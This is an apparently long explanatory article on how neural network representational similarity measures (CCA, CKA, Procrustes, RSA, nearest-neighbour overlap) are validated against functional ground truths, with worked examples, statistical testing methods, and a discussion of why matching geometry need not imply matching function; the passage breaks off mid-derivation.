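# Testing Whether Neural Network Similarity Measures Track Function and Mechanism

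## What similarity scores compute and why they need testing

A neural network similarity measure takes the internal activations of two networks on the same inputs and returns one number for how alike they are. Researchers use these numbers to follow a network through training, to compare wide networks with narrow ones, and to see how closely a small "student" network resembles the larger one it imitates. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) describes about three dozen such measures, which rest on different ideas of what should count as a difference. Two of the most popular gave conflicting results on one of the first questions researchers used them to study. Testing a measure means checking its scores against something known independently about the networks.

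### Two networks, one set of inputs

Two image classifiers with the same architecture and training data can differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and, usually, the order of the training examples. To compare them, we run both on the same $n$ test images and record the activation of every neuron in one layer of each. If the first network's layer has $p$ neurons, its activations form an $n \times p$ matrix $X$, called the representation. Row $i$ holds the layer's response to image $i$, and column $j$ holds neuron $j$'s responses to all the images. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) defines a neuron as this column of responses for the purpose of comparison. The other network gives an $n \times q$ matrix $Y$.

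The two layers can be at different depths (positions counted from the input) and, for most measures, can have different widths. Both must receive the same inputs in the same order, and the result depends on the choice of inputs. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that a score on finite data establishes a match only on the sampled inputs, unless those inputs are rich enough to determine how the layers respond to the others.

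Training puts neurons in no particular order, so neuron 17 of one network has no special tie to neuron 17 of the other, and subtracting $Y$ from $X$ entry by entry would be useless. Every measure is therefore invariant to some changes to a representation, meaning that those changes leave the score the same and the measure cannot distinguish representations that differ only by them. Klabunde and colleagues list the usual candidates. The mildest is reordering the neurons. Orthogonal transformations are rotations and reflections of the activation space. They include reordering and preserve all distances and angles between inputs. Uniform scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number, and translation adds the same vector to every row. Invertible linear maps are much broader, since they can stretch one direction a thousandfold and squeeze another, as long as the change can be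 undone.

Two preparatory steps remove some of these differences. Centring subtracts each column's mean over the inputs. Scaling divides the whole matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) apply both steps before every comparison in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* and call this standard practice. In the formulas below, $X$ and $Y$ are already centred.

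### Measures based on canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the neurons in one network and a weighted sum in the other that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then repeats the search among sums uncorrelated with those already found. With $p \le q$,

$$\rho_i=\max_{w_i,\,v_i}\operatorname{corr}(Xw_i,\,Yv_i),\qquad \text{mean CCA}=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i .$$

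Mean CCA is the average correlation across the best-matching directions of the two layers. It ranges from 0 to 1, and applying any invertible linear map to either layer leaves it unchanged.

Raghu and colleagues wanted that invariance, and there is a good argument for it. The next layer of a network usually begins by multiplying the activations $X$ by a weight matrix $W$, so replacing $X$ with $XA$ and $W$ with $A^{-1}W$ does not change the network's output.

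Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues objected to measures that are invariant to invertible linear maps in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). They proved that once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are input examples, such a measure gives the same score to every full-rank representation, because an invertible map can turn any one of them into any other. Many convolutional layers are that wide. They also argued that the scale of a direction carries information, since gradient descent learns along high-variance directions first and networks trained from different seeds develop similar large principal components.

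The first principal component of a representation is the direction along which the rows of $X$ vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. Each has an eigenvalue $\lambda$, proportional to the variance along it. Raghu and colleagues used principal components to discard noise in SVCCA, a variant of CCA that keeps only enough components to explain 99% of the variance and then runs CCA on them.

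Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, weighted the correlations instead. They had noticed that many canonical directions went on changing long after a network's performance had settled, and they took those directions for noise. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) is

$$\text{PWCCA}=\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_{j}\left|\langle h_i,\,x_j\rangle\right| ,$$

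where $h_i$ is the vector $Xw_i$, normalized to unit length, and $x_j$ is column $j$ of $X$. Each correlation counts in proportion to how much of the first network's activity lies along its direction. In a synthetic case with a known mixture of shared signal and unshared noise, Morcos and colleagues found that the plain mean sank as noise dimensions accumulated, while the weighted mean stayed nearly level.

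The weights come from $X$ alone, so swapping the two networks can change the score. They also remove most of PWCCA's invariance to transformations of $X$, because rotating $X$ changes the $\alpha_i$. Reordering the neurons does not change the sum over $j$, although Klabunde and colleagues list the measure as sensitive to neuron order.

### Linear CKA

Centered kernel alignment begins from pairs of inputs. The matrix $XX^{\top}$ has $n$ rows and $n$ columns, and its entry $(i,j)$ is the inner product of the first network's responses to inputs $i$ and $j$. It is large when the layer responds strongly and similarly to both. The linear version of CKA compares this table with the corresponding one for $Y$:

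$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^{\top},\,YY^{\top}\rangle_F}{\|XX^{\top}\|_F\,\|YY^{\top}\|_F}=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}.$$

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each treated as one long vector, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The second form gives the same number from the covariances between neurons, which saves computation when there are more inputs than neurons. Linear CKA is invariant to rotation, reflection, uniform scaling and, because of centring, translation, but not to uneven stretching. *Contravariance Theory* adds that duplicating some neurons can also change the score, although the copies add no information. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, lists CKA among the most widely used measures for comparing networks across architectures and training settings.

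Kornblith and colleagues showed exactly where CKA parts from CCA. Let $u_i$ and $u'_j$ be the unit vectors that give the inputs' positions along the principal components of $X$ and $Y$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda'_j$. Then

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_i\rho_i^2=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i,j}\langle u_i,u'_j\rangle^2,\qquad \text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\lambda'_j\langle u_i,u'_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j'^2}} .$$

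Both expressions add up the same overlaps. CCA gives every component an equal vote, and CKA weights each overlap by the variance behind it.

How a measure weights principal components can greatly change its score. Suppose two networks' representations each have ten principal components, one with eigenvalue 100 and nine with eigenvalue 1. If the networks share the large component exactly and their small components have nothing in common, one canonical correlation is 1 and nine are 0, so mean CCA is 0.1. Linear CKA is $100^2/(100^2+9)$, or about 0.999. If the networks instead share the nine small components and have unrelated large ones, mean CCA rises to 0.9 and CKA falls below 0.001.

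### Procrustes distance, RSA and shared neighbours

The orthogonal Procrustes distance is what remains after the best possible rotation or reflection of one representation onto the other:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\|XQ-Y\|_F=\left(\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\|X^{\top}Y\|_*\right)^{1/2},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Zero means that one layer is a rotated copy of the other. The minimization requires equal widths, but the right-hand form also works without them. By itself the distance is invariant only to orthogonal transformations; centring and scaling supply the other two invariances. Ding and colleagues report the square, which for scaled representations lies between 0 and 2. In the example above it comes to 0.17 when the networks share the large component and 1.83 when they share the small ones. Procrustes thus sides with CKA there, though less steeply, because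 variance enters it once where CKA in effect squares it.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each network one makes a table $D$ of the distances between all pairs of inputs, lists the $n(n-1)/2$ entries below the diagonal as a vector $v(D)$, and correlates the two lists:

$$\text{RSA}(X,Y)=\operatorname{corr}\big(v(D_X),\,v(D_Y)\big).$$

A high RSA score means that inputs far apart in one network tend to be far apart in the other. RSA is a family of measures whose invariances depend on how the distance between inputs is measured. With Euclidean distance, RSA is invariant to rotation, reflection, translation and uniform scaling. The original version, as Klabunde and colleagues describe it, used the Pearson correlation between rows instead, which is not invariant to rotation. RSA scores in two papers may therefore come from different measures.

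Neighbourhood measures discard most of the distances. For each input $i$, let $N_k^X(i)$ be the set of its $k$ nearest other inputs in $X$. In a compact form that *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) gives, mutual $k$-nearest-neighbour overlap is

$$s_k(X,Y)=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)\right| .$$

This is the average share of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours that stay the same from one network to the other. The related Jaccard similarity divides each overlap by the size of the two neighbour sets' union. Rotation, reflection and uniform scaling don't change the score, and neither does translation if the neighbours are found by Euclidean distance. Any other distortion that preserves each input's nearest neighbours also leaves the score unchanged. The score means little without $k$ and the dataset size $n$. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that it rises to 1 as $k$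 approaches $n$, whatever the networks.

| Measure | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | invariant | invariant | invariant |
| PWCCA | not invariant | invariant | not invariant |
| Linear CKA | invariant | invariant | not invariant |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | invariant | only after scaling to unit norm | not invariant |
| RSA with Euclidean distance | invariant | invariant | not invariant |
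| Mutual k-nearest neighbours | invariant | invariant | not invariant |

### The disagreement over random seeds

Popular similarity measures disagree on whether two networks that differ only in their seed learn the same representations, which Ding and colleagues cited in 2021 as a basic point of disagreement. Raghu and colleagues compared two trainings of one convolutional network with SVCCA and found that the first and last layers were similar and the middle layers were different. A year later, Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA and reported distances "well above zero" in the later layers, even among networks that generalized well, and concluded that the solutions were "quite diverse". Kornblith and colleagues then used CKA and drew the opposite conclusion, that layers in differently seeded networks correspond and that CCA-based measures fail to show it.

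Morcos et al. and Kornblith et al. agreed on some trends, such as wider networks ending up more alike. But they disagreed about the level of similarity, and computing more scores with the same formulas could not resolve this because the formulas weight the components of a representation differently.

Kornblith and colleagues preferred CKA based on the criterion that a layer's closest match in another network should be the layer at the same depth. This criterion rested on the intuition that networks trained from different seeds should be similar. A reader who suspects that such networks differ could take CKA's high scores as a sign that it overlooks the differences. Kornblith and colleagues called measuring similarity "an ill-defined problem" because nobody had settled which aspects of a representation a score should capture.

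The choice of measure continued to affect results. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) argues that large models are converging on a common representation. It reports that first attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend, and its main evidence uses mutual nearest neighbours instead.

### Three claims a score may support

Researchers use a high score to back at least three different claims, and each calls for its own kind of check.

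"Same geometry" means that the inputs are arranged the same way in both activation spaces, up to the invariances of the measure. It is a claim about $X$ and $Y$ and the inputs that produced them.

"Same function" can mean that the networks' outputs agree or that the same information can be read out of both layers. Outputs are easier to compare than hidden layers because they don't need to be aligned. Column 3 of a classifier's output, for example, stands for the same class in both networks. To test what information a layer holds, researchers usually use a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier that takes the layer's activations as input. For example, to find out whether a layer of a language model holds information about sentiment, they train a probe to label sentences as positive or negative and measure its accuracy on new sentences. They keep the network's own weights fixed throughout.

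Two networks have the same mechanism if they get from input to output by the same causal steps. Evidence for this usually comes from intervention. In an ablation, for example, the experimenter removes or silences part of a network, such as a neuron or a principal component, and observes the effect on the output. Experimenters can also build or train a known algorithm into a network so that its mechanism is not in doubt.

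Once an experimenter has measured such a difference for many pairs of networks, the question is whether the similarity scores follow it. CKA and Procrustes distance have no common unit, and nothing guarantees that either rises in a straight line with, say, a gap in probe accuracy. Ding and colleagues therefore use rank correlation, which compares only orderings. Spearman's coefficient replaces each value by its rank and takes the ordinary correlation of the ranks. Kendall's $\tau$ goes through the comparisons two at a time. If $C$ counts the cases in which distance and measured difference put the two in the same order, and $D$ the cases in which they put them in opposite orders, then without ties

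$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

A value of 1 means a larger distance always goes with a larger measured difference, 0 means there is no consistent relation, and −1 means the order is exactly reversed.

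## Choosing a ground truth and scoring a measure against it

Before computing a rank correlation, the experimenter has to choose a ground truth, which is the difference between networks that the scores should follow. This choice determines what a good result means. A measure that orders networks correctly by accuracy may be useless for finding out whether they run the same algorithm.

### Grounding by prediction and grounding by design

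*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, distinguishes two ways to obtain a ground truth. In grounding by prediction, the experimenter measures the networks' outputs and expects networks with different outputs to have different representations. In grounding by design, the experimenter makes groups of networks that differ in a known way and expects representations to be more similar within a group than between groups.

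Grounding by prediction assumes that the difference in outputs comes from the layers being compared. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two networks' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But the layer where the representations differ may not be the one the experimenter chose.

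Networks with the same outputs can have different representations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) counts two representations as functionally similar when the ratio of their accuracies exceeds 0.95. As representational similarity approached 1, the probability of functional similarity also approached 1, but functional similarity was also frequent among dissimilar representations. If a measure assigns a large distance to two networks with the same outputs, this is therefore weak evidence against the measure, since the networks may reach the same answers in different ways.

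Grounding by design assumes that the difference in training changed the representations as the grouping implies. In ReSi, Klabunde and colleagues checked this by looking at the networks' behaviour. They trained graph networks with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the labels randomized. Above 25%, the networks learned hardly anything about the true labels, so the team kept only the groups at 0, 25 and 100%. They concede that two networks that behave identically could still work differently inside.

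One kind of test avoids this assumption. It rotates a network's hidden activations and adjusts the weights to cancel the rotation, so every output stays the same. A statistic meant to describe the network's function should then stay the same too. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, applied such rotations to five language models and checked parallel analysis, which counts how many principal components stand out from noise. In one version of the test, the count changed for 1,141 of 1,200 text passages. Rotation-invariant measures such as linear CKA pass automatically, so the test can only reveal problems in measures that depend on the choice of coordinates.

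### What a pass establishes

Accuracy is the easiest ground truth to obtain, but it is coarse. Two classifiers that each get 10% of the images wrong can disagree on none of the images or on as many as 20%. A measure whose distances follow accuracy gaps detects something related to performance, but it may still miss differences in which images the networks get wrong.

The experimenter can compare individual predictions by counting the inputs on which the networks choose different classes, or by averaging the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their class probabilities over all inputs. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A similarity measure that tracks these numbers tracks behaviour on individual inputs, but only those in the test. Klabunde and colleagues warn that high agreement may only reflect easy inputs, and that inputs unlike the training data tend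 to reveal differences.

Probe accuracy describes a single layer, whereas accuracy and predictions describe the whole network. A similarity measure that follows probe accuracy tracks how much information about the probed property a linear classifier can read from that layer, but the network may never use that information. Karasan cites a 2024 study by Hayne and colleagues in which common similarity measures tracked linearly decodable information more closely than the information the network used.

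An experimenter has to intervene on a network to learn what it uses, for example by ablating part of it. Another option is to feed one network's activations into the later layers of another to test whether the two representations are interchangeable, as *Model Stitching* (2023) does. A measure that predicts the result tracks how later layers use a representation under that intervention. It does not show how the earlier layers produced the representation, and they may have used quite different computations.

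Experimenters usually design groups of networks by training history, for example by training some on true labels and others on random ones. If a measure separates the two groups, it detects some effect of the training. That effect may not be the one the experimenter had in mind, because the groups also differ in accuracy, and a measure could separate them by accuracy alone.

Known algorithms give the most direct evidence about mechanism. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two check for duplicates by counting. They built each algorithm into a transformer and generated 100 variants of it, and all 600 networks reached at least 96% accuracy. Accuracy is a poor ground truth here because it barely separates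 networks that run different algorithms. A measure that does separate them can detect these algorithms in small, purpose-built networks, but it may not do so in a large network that learned its own algorithm.

### The protocol of Ding, Denain and Steinhardt

Ding and colleagues turned grounding by prediction into a procedure that works for any distance $d$ and any function $f$ that assigns a number, such as probe accuracy, to a representation:

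1. Collect a set $S$ of representations that vary along some axis, such as random seed or layer depth.
2. Choose a reference $A$ from $S$, normally the representation with the highest accuracy.
3. For each representation $B$ in $S$, compute the functional difference $|f(A)-f(B)|$ and the distance $d(A,B)$.
4. Report the rank correlation between the two lists, as Kendall's $\tau$ or Spearman's coefficient.

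One of their sets contained 120 representations, from the 12 layers of ten BERT models with different seeds. Probe accuracy depends strongly on depth and weakly on seed, so a measure does well on this set if it responds more to depth than to seed. It also scores better if it detects the small accuracy differences that the seed causes, whereas detecting them would count as an error under a simple rule that seeds should not matter.

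The set must vary in $f$, or there is little to rank. Ding and colleagues trained 100 image classifiers with a mean test accuracy of 90.2% and a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. For these networks they used accuracy on corrupted images as $f$, which varied substantially from seed to seed.

A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Four classifiers A, B, C and D have accuracies of 90, 88, 84 and 77%, and a measure gives these distances:

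| Pair | Accuracy gap (points) | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 2 | 0.20 |
| B–C | 4 | 0.35 |
| A–C | 6 | 0.30 |
| C–D | 7 | 0.60 |
| B–D | 11 | 0.50 |
| A–D | 13 | 0.70 |

With A as the reference, the gaps to B, C and D are 2, 6 and 13 points and the distances are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.70. The two orders agree, so $\tau$ is 1. We leave out the comparison of A with itself, which is zero on both sides. With D as the reference, the gaps to C, B and A are 7, 11 and 13 points, but the distances are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.70. The distances reverse the order of C and B, so one of the three pairs disagrees and $\tau$ falls to 1/3.

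Ding and colleagues give a reason to use the most accurate representation as the reference. Networks can be wrong in many ways, so an inaccurate network may be far from the accurate networks and even farther from inaccurate ones that make different mistakes. If such a network were the reference, the representations closest to it in accuracy could be the most distant from it, and a sound measure would get a poor score. However, measuring distances only from one reference ignores the distances among the other networks.

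The alternative is to use every pair, as ReSi does. The six pairs in the table allow 15 comparisons. The distances get two of them wrong, B–C against A–C and C–D against B–D, so

$$\tau=\frac{13-2}{15}\approx 0.73 .$$

Spearman's coefficient for the same table is 0.89. The two coefficients are on different scales, so a 0.7 in one paper may not match a 0.7 in another.

Even a good measure should score well below 1 on any single test. Ding and colleagues explain that a distance has to reflect every important way representations vary, while $f$ captures only one. Two networks with equal accuracy on a sentiment probe may differ greatly in how they represent grammar, and a measure that detects this difference will score lower on the sentiment test. They therefore look for a measure with consistently high correlations across many functions. They don't define the distance between two networks as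 the difference in their probe accuracies, which would make the correlation perfect, because a handful of probes may not capture all the differences. They found that representations with similar accuracy on familiar data often belonged to networks with very different accuracy on unfamiliar data.

### Scoring designed groups

Designed groups don't come with a number for each pair. They say only which pairs should be closer. For a similarity measure $m$, the requirement is

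$$m(R,R^{*})<m(R,R'),$$

where $R$ and $R'$ come from the same group and $R^{*}$ comes from another. The conformity rate is the share of all such comparisons in which the inequality holds. Suppose A and B in the example learned from correct labels and C and D from partly random ones. Each network has one partner in its group and two networks outside it, which makes eight comparisons. A and B satisfy both of theirs, C satisfies neither, and D satisfies one, so the conformity rate is 5/8. Scores unrelated to the groups would give about 1/2.

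In ReSi, Klabunde and colleagues note that the ratio of between-group to within-group pairs can bias this rate, and they add the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). It is computed by going down a list of the pairs, ordered from most to least similar. Precision is the share of pairs so far that are within-group, and recall is the share of all within-group pairs found so far. The area is, in effect, the average precision as recall rises from 0 to 1, and it equals 1 when every within-group pair comes before every other pair. In the example, the within-group pairs A–B and C–D are first and fifth on the list. Precision is 1/1 at A–B and 2/5 at C–D, and the average is 0.70.

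The chance level of AUPRC depends on the number and size of the groups, because a random ordering has an expected precision about equal to the share of within-group pairs. Five groups of five networks give $5\times 10=50$ within-group pairs out of $25\times 24/2=300$, so chance is about 0.17. Three groups of five give 30 out of 105, or 0.29, and two groups give 20 out of 45, or 0.44. An AUPRC of 0.45 is well above chance with five groups but about at chance with two. Klabunde and colleagues mostly kept two or three groups after their checks on behaviour, so readers need the higher baselines to interpret their tables.

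The ROC curve plots the share of within-group pairs found against the share of other pairs wrongly included, and the area under it has a chance level of 0.5 for any design. *On protocols and measures for the validation of supervised methods* tripled the negative examples in a ranked list, which left the ROC curve unchanged but lowered the precision-recall curve. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, nevertheless favour precision and recall when negatives greatly outnumber positives, because an ROC curve can then look deceptively good. For designed groups, it is sensible to report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) next to its chance level.

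### Pairs that share a network

Ten networks form 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent observations. Each network belongs to nine pairs, so one unusual network can shift nine distances and nine accuracy gaps together. An ordinary significance test assumes the pairs are independent, so its p-value is usually too small.

In ReSi's test against accuracy differences, symmetric measures are starred as significant at the 5% level from a Spearman coefficient of about 0.29, the usual threshold for 45 independent observations. This suggests that the significance test does not correct for the dependence between pairs that share a network. If so, the weaker starred results may well be noise.

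Using a single reference avoids most of this overlap, but the representations are still not independent. The 120 BERT representations came from only ten training runs. Ding and colleagues declined to test differences between measures on that set because a p-value that assumed independence would be invalid.

One remedy is the Mantel test, which ecologists use to compare tables of distances. It keeps the distances between networks fixed, randomly shuffles the accuracies among the networks, and recomputes all the accuracy gaps and their correlation with the distances. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffles with a correlation at least as high as the real one. *Statistical and computational methods for integrating microbiome, host genomics, and metabolomics data* notes that the test works with Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients as well as with ordinary correlation.

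For four networks, we can check all $4!=24$ assignments of accuracies to networks. Four of them, including the real one, give a $\tau$ of at least 0.73, so the p-value is 4/24, or 0.17. If the six pairs were independent, 20 of their 720 possible orderings would give a $\tau$ at least that high, for a p-value of 0.028. All four of the assignments that reach 0.73 give D the lowest accuracy. The apparent evidence came mostly from D, which was inaccurate, far from the other networks, and in half of the pairs.

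The same test works for designed groups. As *Multivariate analyses in microbial ecology* describes, one table holds a 1 for each pair from the same group and a 0 for every other pair, and the experimenter shuffles the group labels. Ten networks can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026) faced the same dependence among pairs, with people instead of networks, in *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments*. Their eight participants formed 28 pairs, and they shuffled the participants' labels 10,000 times.

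Shuffling is valid only if the networks are interchangeable when the measure and the ground truth are unrelated. *Inferential Structure Determination of Chromosomes from Single-Cell Hi-C Data* cites evidence that the Mantel test gives p-values that are too low when neighbouring items resemble each other, because free shuffling destroys that resemblance. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model pose the same problem, so it is safer to shuffle each family as a unit.

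One can resample the networks to compare two measures or to put an interval around a correlation. Ding and colleagues did this with 100 BERT models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. They drew 100 models with replacement, took the most accurate one as the reference, computed the correlation for each measure, and recorded the differences between measures. They repeated this 2,000 times and called a difference significant if its 95% interval excluded zero. When the test uses all pairs of networks, the experimenter should still resample networks rather than pairs, and should drop any pair containing two copies of the same network, because its zero distance and zero accuracy gap would inflate the correlation.

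## Why matching geometry need not mean matching function

The tests in the previous section require similarity scores to follow a functional difference between networks. How well any measure can do this depends on how tightly a network's outputs constrain the geometry of its hidden layers. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied this in the simplest networks with a hidden layer and found that either the geometry or the outputs can change while the other stays the same.

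### Changing one and keeping the other

A two-layer linear network multiplies an input vector $s$ by a weight matrix $W_1$ to get the hidden activations $h$, and multiplies these by a second matrix $W_2$, the readout, to get the output:

$$h=W_1s,\qquad \hat y=W_2h=W_2W_1s .$$

The rows of the representation $X$ are the hidden vectors $h$, one for each input. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ by $QW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes each hidden vector from $h$ to $Qh$. The output stays the same for every possible input because $(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)=W_2W_1$. Raghu and colleagues cited this cancellation in favour of CCA. Most similarity measures are unaffected if $Q$ is a rotation, but $Q$ can also stretch some directions and squeeze others.

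Conversely, we can keep $W_1$ and replace $W_2$ with a different matrix. The hidden activations stay the same, so every similarity measure gives a perfect score, but the outputs can be any linear readout of the layer.

A small numerical example shows both cases. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and let the four inputs be $e_1$, $-e_1$, $e_2$ and $-e_2$. The "plain" network has the identity matrix for both $W_1$ and $W_2$. The "stretched" network has $W_1=\operatorname{diag}(10,\,0.1)$ and a readout that undoes this scaling, $W_2=\operatorname{diag}(0.1,\,10)$.

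| Input | Hidden activations, plain | Hidden activations, stretched | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | (1, 0) | (10, 0) | (1, 0) |
| $-e_1$ | (−1, 0) | (−10, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| $e_2$ | (0, 1) | (0, 0.1) | (0, 1) |
| $-e_2$ | (0, −1) | (0, −0.1) | (0, −1) |

With $X$ for the plain network and $Y$ for the stretched one, $X^\top X=\operatorname{diag}(2,2)$, $Y^\top Y=\operatorname{diag}(200,\,0.02)$ and $Y^\top X=\operatorname{diag}(20,\,0.2)$, so

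$$\text{CKA}=\frac{20^2+0.2^2}{\sqrt{8}\,\sqrt{200^2+0.02^2}}\approx 0.71 .$$

The score can fall much lower in a wider layer. With $d$ directions instead of two, and one of them amplified by a factor $a$ while the others stay as they are,

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{a^2+d-1}{\sqrt d\,\sqrt{a^4+d-1}}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\quad\text{as } a\to\infty .$$

For $d=100$ and $a=100$ the score is 0.10, although the two networks agree on every input.

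Other measures give very different scores for the similarity between the plain and stretched networks. Mean CCA is 1 because it is invariant to invertible linear maps. RSA with Euclidean distances is about 0.01. In the plain network, $e_2$ and $-e_2$ are as far apart as any two inputs, but in the stretched network they are the closest pair.

CCA seems to perform best here, but it can also assign a perfect score to networks that compute different functions. Suppose a "swapped" network has the plain network's $W_1$ and a readout that exchanges the two outputs. If the larger output decides the class, the two networks disagree on all four inputs. Mean CCA is 1 for this pair too, and so is CKA.

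### Which solutions have a fixed geometry

Infinitely many pairs of weight matrices usually reach the lowest possible squared error on a task's training data. Braun and colleagues divided these solutions into classes according to what else the weights minimize. Sizes in the table are squared Frobenius norms.

| Class of solution | What the weights also minimize | Hidden geometry of the training inputs |
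|---|---|---|
| General linear | nothing | almost any |
| Least-squares | size of the overall map $W_2W_1$ | almost any |
| Minimum representation-norm | size of the hidden activations plus size of $W_2$ | unique |
| Minimum weight-norm | size of $W_1$ plus size of $W_2$ | unique |

"Unique" here means unique up to rotation and reflection, so the table of inner products $XX^\top$ is the same for every network in the class. Braun and colleagues call such a geometry task-specific, because the training data determine it completely. They call a geometry task-agnostic if it depends on which of the possible weights the network has.

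General linear solutions have so much freedom because the hidden layer only has to keep the input directions that matter for the task distinguishable. It can stretch these directions by any amount, and it can also carry irrelevant ones as long as the readout cancels them. A least-squares solution must also produce no output for input directions that never occurred in training. This restricts how the network treats unfamiliar inputs but adds no constraint on the geometry of the training inputs.

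Braun and colleagues studied a task in which a network had to place 16 items, such as a pea, in a hierarchy of categories such as "alive", "plant" and "bird". They found a least-squares solution that solved the task even though its 16 hidden vectors traced the outline of an elephant and reflected nothing about the hierarchy. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items close together in the hierarchy had similar hidden vectors. The minimum weight-norm solution mixed the hierarchy with the similarities among the input vectors. Two networks can therefore solve the same task with different geometries, even when both geometries are task-specific, if one minimizes the norm of its representations and the other minimizes the norm of its weights.

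To see how this affects similarity scores, Braun and colleagues let the weights of small networks drift at random while the networks kept solving the task. RSA scores between two networks fluctuated unpredictably whenever either had a task-agnostic geometry, even though neither network's function changed. Scores between task-specific networks stayed constant. The team also tested linear predictivity, which uses regression to predict one layer's activations from another's. On average, it was only slightly higher for networks computing the same function than for networks computing different ones, and it depended mainly on which classes of solution the two networks came from. These were toy simulations with 16 hidden neurons and four training examples, and the team says the exact numbers depend on such choices.

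### What noise and generalization require

A network can generalize well without task-specific geometry. Its error on new data depends only on its outputs, and hence only on the product $W_2W_1$, from which $Q$ cancels. Similarity scores would still be informative in practice if the networks people want all had task-specific geometry for another reason, such as tolerating noise.

Tolerance to noise in the inputs does not require it either. If every entry of the input receives independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, Braun and colleagues show that the expected loss is

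$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\|W_2W_1\|_F^2+\text{constant}.$$

Least-squares solutions minimize this, and almost any geometry is possible among them.

Noise in the weights is different, because it acts on the two matrices separately. With a convenient scaling of the noise in each, the expected loss over $n$ inputs is

$$\frac{1}{2n}\left(\|X\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2\right)+\text{constant}.$$

With weight noise, $Q$ no longer cancels. Squeezing a hidden direction forces the readout to amplify it, which also amplifies the noise. The plain network has $\|X\|_F^2=4$ and $\|W_2\|_F^2=2$, for a sum of 6. The stretched network has 200.02 and 100.01, for a sum of about 300. Weight noise therefore affects the stretched network about 50 times as much, although input noise affects the two equally. The lowest possible sum for this task is about 5.66, and a network reaches it only by scaling both directions equally,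 which gives it the plain network's geometry.

When noise is added to the weights, only solutions with the smallest representation norm minimize the loss. Braun and colleagues suggest that pressure toward such solutions, for example from training methods that favour small weights, may explain why separate networks often arrive at similar representations. If so, a high similarity score is partly evidence that the two networks were under the same pressure. Braun and colleagues conclude that researchers should not assume that geometry and function are linked without a specific reason.

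### Nonlinear and trained networks

Most networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron, commonly the ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A general $Q$ mixes neurons before the ReLU acts and so changes the output. Some changes to the network still leave the output the same. One can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, duplicate a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or add "nuisance" neurons, which have arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero.

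Braun and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognize handwritten digits. They turned a geometry organized by digit into one unrelated to the digits without changing the outputs at all. When they required only the predicted labels on the training images to stay the same, they could make the activations for 1,024 images form a picture of two elephants.

The noise results also carried over. Without noise, none of the changes raised the test error, but under weight noise it rose faster in the rescaled networks and in those with nuisance neurons than in the originals. Duplication did less harm because the noise in the two copies partly averages out.

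These results show which networks can exist but give little evidence of how often training produces them. Braun and colleagues had to alter their trained networks to get the strange geometries. The original networks had started from small weights, which tends to produce task-specific representations. In networks trained this way, geometry may follow function more closely than the theory guarantees.

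Evidence about ordinary training comes from Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* They studied the last hidden layer of classifiers and language models, where each class or possible next word $y$ has a weight vector $g(y)$ and its probability is proportional to $\exp(f(s)^\top g(y))$. Here $f(s)$ is the layer's response to input $s$. Choose a reference class $y_0$, and for any other class

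$$\log\frac{p(y\mid s)}{p(y_0\mid s)}=f(s)^\top\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big).$$

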